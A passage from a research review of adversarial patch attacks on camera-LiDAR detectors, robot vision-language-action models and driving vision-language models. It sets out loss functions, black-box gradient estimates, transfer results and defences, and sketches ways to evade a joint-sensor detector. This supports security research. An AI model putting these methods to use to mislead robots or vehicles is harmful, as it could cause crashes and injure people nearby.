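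The abstract's main figure, a fall in mAP from 0.824 to 0.353, thus comes from one model in one scene. The road patch barely affected the four object-sensitive fusion models. The object patch worked on all six fusion models, lowering the target's average score from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 threshold for counting as a detection. Other objects in the scene were almost unaffected. LiDAR provided some protection, since the target's score fell by 79% on average in the fusion models and by 90% in the camera-only model.

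The image network may explain the difference in sensitivity. Both globally sensitive models use a transformer, which can spread a patch's influence across the image through attention. Most object-sensitive models use a convolutional network, which focuses on small neighbourhoods of the image. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the sensitive areas moved towards the objects. This supports the explanation, but they show only the new sensitivity map and don't repeat the road attack.

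The attack weakens with distance. A larger road patch, 3 by 5 metres, lowered BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% at 9 metres, 9% at 9.5 metres and less than 1% at 10 metres. In a driving simulator, a 1-metre square on a vehicle still lowered the model's score by 78% at 15 metres, while a half-metre square lowered it by only 4%.

For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed the road patch and photographed three people standing near it with a phone on a tripod. They replaced the front camera's images in 30 frames of an existing dataset with these photographs and kept the dataset's LiDAR measurements. The people stood where pedestrians had stood in the original frames, so the two inputs roughly matched. The people's average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This is good evidence that the printed pattern works through a real camera, but no LiDAR scanned the scene with the patch in it. The researchers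 also didn't test the attack on a moving car, where the patch would soon leave the range in which it works.

### Sound

No published study seems to optimise a visual patch and an audio signal together, so there is no success rate for such an attack. Results for image and text can't be used to estimate one, because sound has to travel through a room to a microphone and may have to arrive while the patch is in view.

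A convincing study would average over echoes, background noise and timing as well as the usual camera changes. As with image-text attacks, it would also have to test the patch and the sound separately, because a model that mixes audio and image features early may be vulnerable to the patch alone, as the camera-LiDAR models were.

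## Patches against robots that follow language instructions

Misleading a vision-language-action model (VLA) for a second or two can spoil the rest of a robot's task, because a wrong movement, unlike a wrong caption, changes what the model sees next. Most patches against VLAs contain no readable words, unlike signs that give a machine written orders. The attacker changes only the model's visual input, not the user's instruction.

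### How a small error grows

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu and colleagues describe OpenVLA as a chain of functions:

action = A( LLM( P( E(x) ), c ) )

Here x is the camera image and c is the instruction. The image encoder E, the projector P and the language model work much as they do in a VLM. E combines the features of two networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The action head A turns the language model's internal vectors into seven numbers. Three specify how the gripper moves, three how it rotates, and one whether it opens or closes.

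Other VLAs differ mainly in the last step. OpenVLA predicts the seven numbers one after another, as if they were words. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, predicts eight steps at once, and the robot carries out this "chunk" in 0.4 seconds. π0 and π0.5 start with random movements and remove the noise in several rounds, much as a diffusion model makes a picture.

In the simulated LIBERO-Long tasks, a run can last 520 steps, or 65 chunks. If each chunk had an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, the robot would succeed 0.99^65 = 52% of the time. With a 5% chance per chunk, it would succeed less than 4% of the time. Real errors aren't independent and can compound, because a VLA learns from demonstrations in which things mostly go right, and one bad movement can put the arm in a position the model rarely encountered in training.

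In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how similar OpenVLA's actions were with and without a patch, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.52 with a patch of random noise and 0.48 with an optimised one. The robot completed 66.2% of LIBERO's Spatial tasks with the random patch but only 39.0% with the optimised one. A small difference in average similarity can therefore accompany a large difference in task success, though the averages may hide a few large errors.

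### Pushing the action off course

Taowen Wang and colleagues introduced the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) in 2025. It optimises a patch to maximise

L = average of | a - a' |²

where a is the correct action and a' is the action the model predicts with the patch in view. The average covers frames and instructions from many tasks, so one patch can disrupt all of them. The attacker doesn't choose what the robot does instead.

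UADA is very effective when the attacker has the victim's weights. In tests by Lu and colleagues, OpenVLA completed 76.5% of LIBERO tasks without a patch, 71.7% with random noise, and none with a UADA patch aimed at three of the seven numbers. The same objective was weaker against models the attacker hadn't optimised on. It lowered success from 98.25% to 41.25% on an OpenVLA-OFT model trained for all four LIBERO suites, and barely affected π0.

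The UADA loss depends on the final action, so the attacker needs the whole model. Other attacks need only the first part of the model. EDPA, the attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, uses a patch that pushes the image encoder's output vectors away from those of the clean image and from the vector of the instruction. The attacker doesn't need to know how the robot represents actions.

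### UPA-RFAS: features, attention and meaning

Lu and colleagues built UPA-RFAS for an attacker who has full access to one VLA, the surrogate, but none to the robot's own model. The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, about 5%. The attacker maximises

L = L_1 + 10 * L_con + L_PAD + 0.5 * L_PSM

The first two terms act on the projected image features. L_1 adds up how far the patch moves them. L_con is a contrastive loss, which compares each image with others in the same batch. Maximising it makes a patched image resemble its own clean version less, relative to other patched images.

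The argument for transfer assumes that the victim's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's. In that case,

change in victim ≥ σ * change in surrogate - ε

where σ is the smallest factor by which the linear function can stretch a change, and ε limits the part it misses. When Lu and colleagues fitted such a function between two models, it explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features. They don't report σ, though. They also suggest that the models share only a low-dimensional part of their features, in which case σ could be close to zero and the inequality would guarantee nothing. The case for transfer therefore depends on the experiments.

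L_PAD is a loss that directs attention to the patch. It measures how much the patch's share of attention grows, compared with a clean run, among the 30% of instruction tokens that attend most strongly to the image. The loss rewards this growth and adds a penalty unless it exceeds the largest growth anywhere else by at least 0.1. Another term penalises growth outside the patch, but it has no effect once the patch gains attention, because the shares always add up to 1.

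L_PSM, the semantic term, controls what the patch resembles once the model attends to it. The attacker picks short phrases for actions and directions, such as "pick up", "open" and "left", and computes

L_PSM = α * log Σ exp( v · p_k / τ ) - β * ( v · t )

Here v is the average feature vector of the image tokens under the patch, p_k is the vector of the k-th phrase, and t is the vector of the current instruction. All have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine. The sum runs over the phrases, and its logarithm grows when v moves closer to any p_k. The last term grows when v moves away from t. The paper sets α = 1, β = 0.5 and τ = 0.3.

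In an invented example with two phrases, v starts at right angles to both and has a cosine of 0.3 with the instruction. The term equals log 2 - 0.15 = 0.54. If the attack raises v's cosine with the phrase "pick up" to 0.6 and lowers its cosine with the instruction to 0, the term rises to log(e² + 1) = 2.13. The model then receives image tokens that resemble a command the user didn't give, which makes the attack cross-modal even though the text stays the same. The two parts of the term can conflict when the instruction contains "pick up", but v can then move towards another phrase.

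To help the patch transfer, the method also adds faint noise to each training image before updating the patch. The noise is at most 2 of 255 brightness levels and is chosen to weaken the patch's effect on the features, so the patch is trained to work despite it.

### How far UPA-RFAS transfers

Lu and colleagues optimised patches on OpenVLA and tested them on other models, with 100 runs per suite. The table gives average task success and, for comparison, the best result from the older objectives (UADA and related ones).

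| Robot model | No patch | Older objective, simulated data | UPA-RFAS, simulated data | Older objective, real data | UPA-RFAS, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% | 84.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% |

The paper labels the last two columns "physical", which refers to the real-robot recordings used to make the patch. But the tests appear to have taken place in the simulator, as with one of DURA's results.

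The attack transfers well to close relatives of OpenVLA and poorly to π0, which has a different architecture and training data. On π0, the success rate fell from 92% to 86%, a difference of 24 runs out of 400. The transfer tests did not include a random patch for comparison, and random noise alone lowered OpenVLA's success rate by nearly 5 points.

The feature losses contribute most to the attack's effect. When Lu and colleagues removed both feature losses, success on the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT models rose from 61.50% to 85.75%. Removing the semantic term raised it only to 63.50%, a difference of eight runs in 400, and removing the attention term raised it to 62.50%. The choice of phrases for the semantic term seemed to matter more. Success was 71.25% with only action phrases and 75.00% with only directions. But both of these patches were less effective than the one with no semantic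 term, which is hard to explain if the term helps. Repeating each optimisation from several random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance.

Size had a clearer effect. A patch covering 3% of the image left success at 79.75%, while one covering 10% cut it to 20.75%.

### A patch made on the ancestor model

An attacker may not have a VLA on which to optimise patches. Developers usually make a VLA by fine-tuning a public VLM. Pang and colleagues optimised patches on this VLM alone, which they call the ancestor, and tested them on the VLAs derived from it. OpenVLA and UniVLA are derived from Prismatic-7B, and π0.5 is derived from PaliGemma-3B.

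Their visual loss compares the image tokens of the clean and patched pictures after the projector. Let s_ij be the cosine between clean token i and patched token j. The attack minimises

L_VIS = average of log( exp( s_ii / τ ) / Σ_j exp( s_ij / τ ) ) + 2 * average of s_ii

The logarithm falls when a patched token no longer matches the clean token in its own position better than it matches the other clean tokens. The logarithm wouldn't change if every cosine fell by the same amount, so the last term directly lowers the cosine between each patched token and its clean counterpart. Both averages cover the whole image, so the patch has to affect tokens far outside its own area.

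A semantic loss targets words for the task's object, its attributes and its position. The attack takes the image tokens' vectors from a middle layer of the language model and multiplies them by the vectors the model uses to choose its next word. A large product means that the image token carries something like that word, so the attack lowers the product. The instruction affects this loss only by helping to select the words, because Prismatic places the image before the text and its image tokens can't draw on the instruction.

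The joint attack uses only the visual loss for 300 rounds, then adds the semantic loss whenever the patched and clean tokens are different enough. Delaying the semantic loss made the attack stronger. The robot succeeded on 39.0% of Spatial tasks under the staged attack, compared with 42.0% with the visual loss alone and 47.0% with both losses active from the start.

The table shows success across the four LIBERO suites for patches optimised with LIBERO images. The patches covered 5% of the image at random positions. Pang and colleagues ran 500 trials per suite and averaged the results over five patches.

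| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% |
| Plain grey | 48.15% | 74.35% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% |
| UPA-RFAS, adapted to the ancestor | 41.50% | 55.85% |
| Joint ancestor attack | 33.20% | 45.95% |

Random noise alone produced more than half of the fall in success on each model. The optimised pattern lowered success by a further 16 points on OpenVLA and 22 on UniVLA, a real effect but much smaller than the total fall. Random noise did less harm in the tests by Lu and colleagues, perhaps because they chose positions where the patch wouldn't cover objects.

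The attacker didn't need images from the robot's own tasks. Patches optimised on BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings, left OpenVLA with a success rate of 32.90% and UniVLA with 46.85%. However, the patch had to be made on a model suitably related to the victim. A joint patch made on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but not its encoder, left OpenVLA's success rate at 43.78%. One made on PaliGemma left it at 48.73%, which was no more effective than random noise.

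The attack failed on π0.5. The success rate was 96.6% without a patch, 94.6% with random noise, and 93.6% with a joint patch made on PaliGemma. Pang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed the features inherited from PaliGemma too much for the patch to work, and that removing noise from the movements over several rounds also smooths away the patch's influence. They didn't test these explanations separately. A UADA patch made on OpenVLA lowered the success rate to between 82.9% and 87.7%, so the smoothing doesn't remove a patch's influence completely.

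### A patch under a chosen object

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to disrupt how a robot handles one particular object. Their Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA) places a flat, square patch 25 centimetres wide on the table beneath the object. Moving the patch beneath another object makes that object the target, with no further optimisation.

The attacker has the weights of FastWAM, a world action model, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. The optimisation projects one patch into the views of the fixed camera and the wrist camera, with the right perspective, and hides the parts that objects cover. It then maximises the difference between the clean and patched vectors in the last layer before the action. One version measures the overall distance between the vectors, and another only the angle. Neither requires the attacker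 to specify a wrong movement, so tasks that need different movements can share a patch.

Liu and colleagues optimised the patch on LIBERO-Long and tested it on all four suites, with 100 runs per suite and model. The table shows average success for the angle version. DRIFT, the strongest rival on most of the models, attacks VLAs that remove noise from their movements. The researchers adapted it to FastWAM and used the same patch size and placement.

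| Robot model | No patch | Random patch | DRIFT | OAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to make the patch) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 40.75% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 56.00% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 45.00% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 55.25% | 50.00% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 34.75% | 26.00% |

The result for π0 shows that a model can be vulnerable even if it produces movements by removing noise. However, π0 and π0.5 are different models, and a large square under the object is a stronger attack than a small one at a random position. Results also differed between suites, which the averages don't show. On Cosmos Policy, success fell to 7% on Object tasks but only to 74% on Spatial tasks.

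Liu and colleagues tested whether the patch's position determines which object the attack affects. They used the six LIBERO-Long tasks with two movable objects and put the patch beneath the second. Only 7 of 300 runs succeeded, but in 265 of the 293 failures the robot had still handled the first object as required. This is good evidence that the patch's effect is local, but it doesn't show that the optimised pattern is why only the second object was affected. A robot that follows the instruction in order would finish with the first object before it had any difficulty with the second. The test also didn't include a random patch for comparison, although one had cut FastWAM's success on LIBERO-Long from 93% to 42%.

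The patch's position also affected the strength of the attack. π0's success rate was 26.00% with the patch under the object, but 50.50% to 82.50% with the same pattern at three fixed positions on the table. The optimisation had placed the patch only beneath objects, which may explain part of the gap.

### Trials with real robots

There is much less evidence from physical robots than from these simulations. Lu and colleagues tested UPA-RFAS on a real robot with three tasks, three times each, and every attacked run failed. They present this as a qualitative result and do not report how often the robot succeeded with a harmless printed patch. Liu and colleagues report that both printed versions of their patch disrupted a real robot, but they describe the set-up and results only in a supplement. Pang and colleagues used real photographs but no physical robot.

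Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres instead of a flat patch. They attacked π0 and RDT, another VLA that generates movements by diffusion, without using either model's gradients. The computer changes every pixel of the pattern by a small random amount c in one direction or the other, given by Δ, and runs the robot once with the change and once with its opposite. It estimates the gradient as

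g = [ L(p + cΔ) - L(p - cΔ) ] / ( 2cΔ )

Two runs are enough to adjust the whole pattern, but the estimate is rough. The optimisation took about a week on one high-end processor, with 500 rounds for each combination of model and task.

Across 13 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, the ball reduced average success by 31.2% to 39.9%. In harder scenes, success fell to 2.1% for RDT and 1.9% for π0, but those scenes also had random lighting and clutter, which can cause failures on their own. Yang and colleagues report a "sim-to-real transfer rate" of 81.4% to 82.2% on a real two-armed robot.

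### A second robot in the picture

A single patch can disrupt many different tasks by causing an error about the robot's arm, because almost every task requires the model to know where its own arm is. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, found signs of such an error in the encoder's features. A UADA patch produced strong robot-like features at its own position while leaving most of the image unchanged. They call this a "phantom robot" because the effect resembles adding another arm to the scene.

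UADA's loss has no term for the robot's appearance, so this strategy evidently emerged from the optimisation. The result is also consistent with Lu and colleagues' observation that UADA patches looked like a gripper. They considered this overfitting and wrote that their own patch, UPA-RFAS, avoids imitating objects, but Wang and colleagues found that it had similar robot-like effects. A patch can resemble an arm in the encoder's features even if it doesn't look like one to people.

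VLA-Hijack, another 2026 attack, instead weakens the features of the real arm. It also changes features across much of the image, perhaps because the arm's features are hard to suppress on their own. These comparisons show that successful attacks coincide with changes in how the model represents the arm. Wang and colleagues included a more direct test in their set of attacks by pasting a picture of an extra arm into the scene.

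### Harm after the patch is gone

Removing a patch restores the camera's view but doesn't put the arm back where it should be. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a robot could still finish its task after a patch was removed. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA patches in simulation, removed the patch at a chosen moment, and let the model continue with a clean view for its remaining steps.

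This requires restarting the simulator from exactly the same state under different conditions. Wu and colleagues found that LIBERO's standard snapshots omit details such as the gripper's internal command, and this omission can change the robot's first movement after a restart. They saved the missing details and checked that a restarted run reproduced the original.

They also had to separate the attack's effect from the effect of disturbance in general. In one control, they replaced the patch with random noise. In two others, they left the view clean and added errors to the robot's actions, as large as those the attack had caused. These errors changed direction at random in one control and kept a single direction in the other. The table shows how often the robot finished its task after a disturbance lasting five chunks, or two seconds, starting when the patch first had a measurable effect.

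| Disturbance before recovery | LIBERO-Long | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Matched errors in one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Matched errors in random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Random-noise patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Neither the size of the errors nor a steady direction therefore explains the patch's lasting harm, and Wu and colleagues don't identify the cause. The original OpenVLA was even more fragile. After five chunks, it recovered in 42.4% of runs with random noise and in about 3% with the adversarial patch, although this comparison included only 33 runs.

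Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps.

Wu and colleagues also trained an add-on to the model to act correctly in states caused by attacks, even with a patch still in view. Success on LIBERO-Long rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when the add-on became active after one chunk, but only to 20.5% when it became active after five. Ordinary fine-tuning on patched images did about as well (48.7% and 21.8%), so the delay mattered more than the training method. These rates come from 26 episodes per run and one family of attacks, but they suggest that a defence that takes two seconds to respond loses much of its benefit.

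### Checking the picture against the joints

Wang and colleagues use the phantom robot to detect attacks. Their defence compares the arm's position as measured by the robot's joint sensors, whose readings a patch in front of the camera can't change, with its position as inferred from the encoder's features.

It first uses the joint readings, the known shape of the arm and the camera's calibration to mark the image tokens where the arm should appear. It then scores how robot-like each token is:

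score = D_B(z) - D_R(z)

D_R is the squared distance from the token's feature vector z to typical robot features, and D_B is the distance to typical background features. Both allow for how much such features normally vary. A softmax turns the scores into weights w_k, and the inconsistency is

D = √( Σ w_k * d_k² )

where d_k is the distance from token k to the nearest token where the arm should be. In an invented example, a clean image has 98% of the weight on the arm and 2% two squares away, so D = √( 0.02 * 4 ) = 0.3. A phantom robot that draws 30% of the weight six squares away raises it to √( 0.3 * 36 ) = 3.3. The score can also detect attacks that suppress the real arm, because the weights have to go somewhere else.

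If D exceeds a threshold, the defence looks for the pixels outside the expected arm region that contribute most to D. It blocks the corresponding tokens from the encoder's attention, a few at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the number of blocked tokens reaches a limit. The defence doesn't require retraining the VLA or collecting examples of attacks.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on OpenVLA and π0 in LIBERO, and on a real WidowX arm. They report that it detects patches more accurately than existing detectors and improves task success under attack. They also tried two adaptive attacks, one that preserves the features of the real arm and one that directly minimises the inconsistency D. Both adaptations made the attack less effective, which suggests that disrupting the robot conflicts with keeping D low.

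The formula suggests ways around the defence that the two strategies don't cover. A patch attached to the arm has d_k = 0, so its robot-like features add nothing to D, and the search for suspicious pixels skips that region. The arm patch in VLA-Fool made every trial fail, so this position deserves its own adaptive test. An object-associated patch raises a similar problem, because it lies where the gripper has to go and d_k shrinks as the arm approaches. A sign with a written command could also avoid detection, since it can mislead the model about its task without changing where the arm appears to be.

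## Patches against driving systems built on vision-language models

An object detector identifies and locates objects in an image. A driving VLM can also describe the scene, recommend a manoeuvre and give a reason for it. A patch can corrupt any of these outputs while leaving others correct. For example, a model may overlook a pedestrian but still brake for a red light, or mention the pedestrian but recommend accelerating.

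Studies also measure failure at different points. Some count wrong answers about single frames, while others check whether the path planned for the next few seconds would hit something. In closed-loop tests, researchers can count collisions and departures from the route.

### When the reason and the path disagree

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, which write out their reasoning before they produce a path. The attack corrupted the text input with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, and left the camera images unchanged. It isn't a patch attack, but it shows that a model's stated reasoning may have little to do with how it drives.

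On 195 recorded scenes, the attacker could try many corruptions and keep one that worked. This changed the first model's stated plan in 83% of scenes. In those cases, 6.9% of the paths would have led to a collision, 1.4 percentage points fewer than with clean text. When the attacker instead searched for text that made the path worse, the attack succeeded in 34% of scenes, and the collision rate rose by 5.8 points to 15.6%. In the newer model, altered reasoning was more consistently associated with an increase in collisions. A patch study that scores only the model's words therefore gives limited information about where the car would go.

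### Three driving models in CARLA

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, March 2026) compared patch attacks on three open, camera-only models in CARLA, a driving simulator. A companion paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a patch made for one of these models also works on the others.

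| Model | Image encoder | Link between image and language |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Layers of the language model attend to the image vectors |
| OmniDrive (Omni-L version) | EVA-02-L | A small projector network |
| LeapVAD | Qwen-VL-7B | A list of critical objects, passed to a fast and a slow decision process |

In the first scenario, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and the patch fills a one-metre-square advertising panel on a bus shelter. The attacker wants the model to output advice to accelerate because the road is clear. In the second, the car travels at 85 km/h in the right-hand lane of a highway, next to a concrete barrier. The patch is on a billboard 2 metres wide and 1 metre high, and the target output is advice to turn right to exit the highway.

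### Estimating a gradient from answers

The attacker sees only the model's text, so the first step is to turn the text into a number. Fernandez and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to compare each answer with the target sentence:

L = 1 - cos( answer, target )

Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate the gradient of L much as Yang and colleagues did for their patterned ball, by testing the patch p with a random noise pattern ε added and then subtracted. NES combines the results from several patterns before each change to the patch. With N patterns, the estimate is

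g = 1/(Nσ) * Σ [ L(p + σε_i) - L(p - σε_i) ] * ε_i

and the new patch is p - αg, where σ sets the strength of the noise and α the size of the step. In an invented example, the first pattern gives a loss of 0.60 when added and 0.70 when subtracted, so the patch moves towards it. The second gives 0.66 and 0.64, so the patch moves slightly away from it.

Fernandez and colleagues used 20 patterns per round for 150 rounds, which they count as about 6,000 queries. They also averaged every loss over five altered copies of the image, as in EOT, so the actual number of queries is presumably closer to 30,000. The copies varied by only 5 pixels in position and 10% in brightness, with small changes in contrast, which is far less than a bus shelter's appearance varies from a passing car.

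The search is also very short for a patch of this size. The bus-shelter patch has 786,432 colour values, and with 20 random patterns the estimated gradient typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.005 with the true gradient. NES can make progress from such rough estimates, but usually needs many rounds.

### What the three models said

The researchers took a frame every half second as the car approached, and counted a success when the model recommended the target action. They also searched the model's description for words such as "pedestrian" or "barrier".

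| | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target action, crosswalk | 73.1% | 71.8% | 68.4% |
| Target action, highway | 79.2% | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Unsafe action without a patch | 3.8% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | 92.3% | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| Pedestrian mentioned, patch | 21.2% | 34.8% | 48.2% |
| Barrier mentioned, no patch | 88.5% | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| Barrier mentioned, patch | 47.9% | 58.3% | 52.1% |

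LeapVAD sometimes mentioned the hazard but still recommended the wrong manoeuvre. On the highway, it recommended turning right in 81.7% of frames and mentioned the barrier in 52.1%. These add up to 133.8%, so it must have done both in at least a third of frames. By the same calculation, it mentioned the pedestrian at the crosswalk and still recommended accelerating in at least 17% of frames. The word search used to count mentions is crude, though, because it counts "crossing" as a mention of a pedestrian even in a sentence that says the crossing is clear.

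Fernandez and colleagues suggest that the barrier remained in more descriptions than the pedestrian because larger objects are harder to suppress. The target sentences may also explain the difference. The crosswalk target describes the road as clear, so the optimisation rewards leaving out the pedestrian, while the highway target doesn't mention a barrier.

The comparison doesn't report the number of trials. The Dolphins success rates are consistent with 52 crosswalk frames and 48 highway frames, about what five drives per scenario would produce. With 100 frames per architecture, the difference between the highest and lowest combined success rates (76.0% and 73.5%) would be two or three frames, so the results don't support a ranking of the architectures.

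The patch was also very effective for its size. At 10 metres from the crosswalk, it spanned 5% to 7% of the image's width, so it covered less than 1% of its area. At 25 metres it would have covered about 0.1%, yet the paper reports success rates of 82% to 91% against OmniDrive between 10 and 25 metres. By contrast, the robot attack DURA had only a modest effect with a patch covering up to 1% of the image, even with full access to the model.

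The frame counts for the highway trials also seem too high for the stated speed. The billboard is visible for 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h would cover in 3.4 seconds, or about seven frames. The paper reports 8 to 12 frames per trial and, for LeapVAD, an average of 7.8 successful frames in a row. The car may have driven more slowly than stated, but independent replication would be valuable.

Both papers call these tests closed-loop, but they describe recording the drives and then having the models process the frames. Neither reports collisions, lane departures or how much of the route the car completed. The results are therefore best read as wrong recommendations about a series of frames, and they don't show how the car would have driven.

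### Does a patch work on another architecture?

To test transfer, Fernandez and colleagues made one patch for each model and scenario and tested each patch on all three models, with five trials per combination. Each cell gives the success rate at the crosswalk, then on the highway.

| Patch made for | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0%, 78.3% | 58.3%, 61.7% | 62.1%, 65.4% |
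| OmniDrive | 61.7%, 64.2% | 84.4%, 85.7% | 68.5%, 70.8% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2%, 68.1% | 72.1%, 74.3% | 71.7%, 73.9% |

Every patch thus worked more than half the time on models it wasn't made for. The paper defines the transfer rate as

success on the other model / success on the model the patch was made for

and reports rates from 0.73 to 0.92. One entry in each scenario is wrong by this definition. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive at the crosswalk, 72.1 / 71.7 is 1.01, but the paper prints 0.85. That is what one gets by dividing by 84.4, OmniDrive's rate with its own patch. The highway entry has the same error.

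Fernandez and colleagues say that patches transfer most easily between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both have CLIP-based image encoders, and that OmniDrive's different encoder partly isolates it. In the corrected figures, however, patches transfer best between LeapVAD and OmniDrive in both scenarios, and OmniDrive replaces Dolphins as the model most exposed to patches made for others. Most of the weakness may still lie in the encoder, but these results don't show that sharing an encoder type explains the transfer. The paper calls OmniDrive's encoder EVA-CLIP, so the three encoders may be too closely related for a clear test.

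A universal patch optimised on all three models succeeded 64.3% of the time on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. At the crosswalk, the LeapVAD patch did slightly better than the universal patch on Dolphins and OmniDrive, although it was optimised without using either model. Attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time when the three models' predictions were combined.

The trials without an attack had no patch, so part of the apparent transfer may be an effect that any unfamiliar picture would have, as random-noise patches did in the robot tests by Pang and colleagues. An ordinary advertisement on the same panel would have been an easy control.

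The two papers also disagree about how vulnerable the models are. With the same scenario and optimiser settings, the crosswalk patch succeeded on OmniDrive 71.8% of the time in the comparison and 84.4% in the transfer study. The comparison says at one point that the optimiser queried Dolphins, which would make its OmniDrive figure a transfer result, but in the transfer study, patches optimised on Dolphins succeeded on OmniDrive 58.3% of the time.

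### Covering the whole vehicle

A flat patch works only from angles where the camera can see it. Suppose the patch is on the back of a car and a camera views the car from eight evenly spaced directions. The patch appears at full width from directly behind and at 71% of its width from the two rear corners. From the other five, it is edge-on or hidden.

The Universal Camouflage Attack (UCA) avoids this by covering the entire vehicle with an adversarial texture. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, optimised the texture against Dolphins, mainly with full access to the model. A renderer that can pass gradients back to the texture draws the painted car from many viewpoints. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the features of the painted car and those of the normal one at several layers of the encoder and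 projector. The loss uses no text, so the attack doesn't depend on the user's question.

Kong and colleagues trained on 6,000 CARLA images taken at distances of 5 and 10 metres, from eight directions and at three camera pitches. The table shows how often each design produced a wrong answer about the plan, other traffic's predicted behaviour, or the scene's contents.

| Design | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
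|---|---|---|---|
| Random texture | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DGA, a patch | 28% | 20% | 10% |
| FCA, an earlier full-vehicle texture | 26% | 24% | 4% |
| UCA | 78% | 56% | 28% |

UCA did much better than the patch. Covering the vehicle can't be the whole reason, since FCA also covers it and did no better than the patch on average. Both older designs targeted object detectors, so UCA's advantage probably comes largely from a loss that targets the VLM's own features. The rate was much higher for planning than for perception, which is further evidence that a model can describe the scene correctly and still choose the wrong manoeuvre.

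UCA was weakest at the lowest camera pitch, 22.5 degrees, which is the closest to a dashboard camera's view, even though Kong and colleagues used three times as many training images from that pitch as from each of the other two. At a distance of 5 metres, a camera at this pitch is about 1.9 metres above the point it is aimed at, compared with 4.6 metres at the highest pitch, which is more like a view from a bridge. The attack's success rate also fell from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10, and a driver following at highway speed would be much further back. The researchers tested the texture only on simulated images and did not use the answers to control a car.

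### From a wrong answer to a crash

Even a single wrong answer can be hard to score. Guo and colleagues used a language model to judge PhysPatch. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, instead measured how many words the answers before and after an attack shared. Their attack, which adds faint noise to driving videos, succeeded less often on Dolphins (46.2%) than on the general-purpose models Video-LLaVA (71%) and Qwen2.5-VL (84.2%). They take this as a sign that driving models are more robust. But two descriptions can share few words and mean the same thing, so a model trained to answer in a fixed style could look robust by this measure.

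A planner's output is easier to check, because researchers can calculate whether the path would come too close to something. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of planners that produce paths directly, reports that universal patches raised the share of plans with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for one planner, DiffusionDrive.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes a closed-loop test, in which the attacked model controls the car. One patch is optimised to minimise the sum of the squared distances from the car to the points on its planned path, which pulls those points towards the car and makes the car stop. The CARLA simulator displays the patch while the agent drives, and records lane infractions, deviation from the route and the share of the route completed.

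*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested LMDrive, a driving VLM that also uses LiDAR, in closed loop, adding noise to the camera images instead of a patch. The average driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, fell from 49.3 to 40.0 out of 100. Route completion fell from 59.3% to 54.6%, less than it varied between clean runs, so the clearer effect was on infractions such as running red lights.

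They also tested printed patches on two kinds of small robot vehicle, JetBot and LIMO, on a model road. Dolphins chose the manoeuvre, and a second language model converted it into wheel speeds and steering angles. The patches were on a stop sign and on another small vehicle used as an obstacle. The robots completed the route without a collision in 13 of 18 runs without patches and in 2 of 18 with them. In one attacked run, a LIMO drove straight into the obstacle. This is the most direct evidence that a printed patch can make a VLM-driven vehicle crash, and it goes further than CHAI's robot-car test, which scored answers to photographs. But no runs had a harmless sticker in the same places, and a sticker on a stop sign could cause driving errors just by covering part of it.

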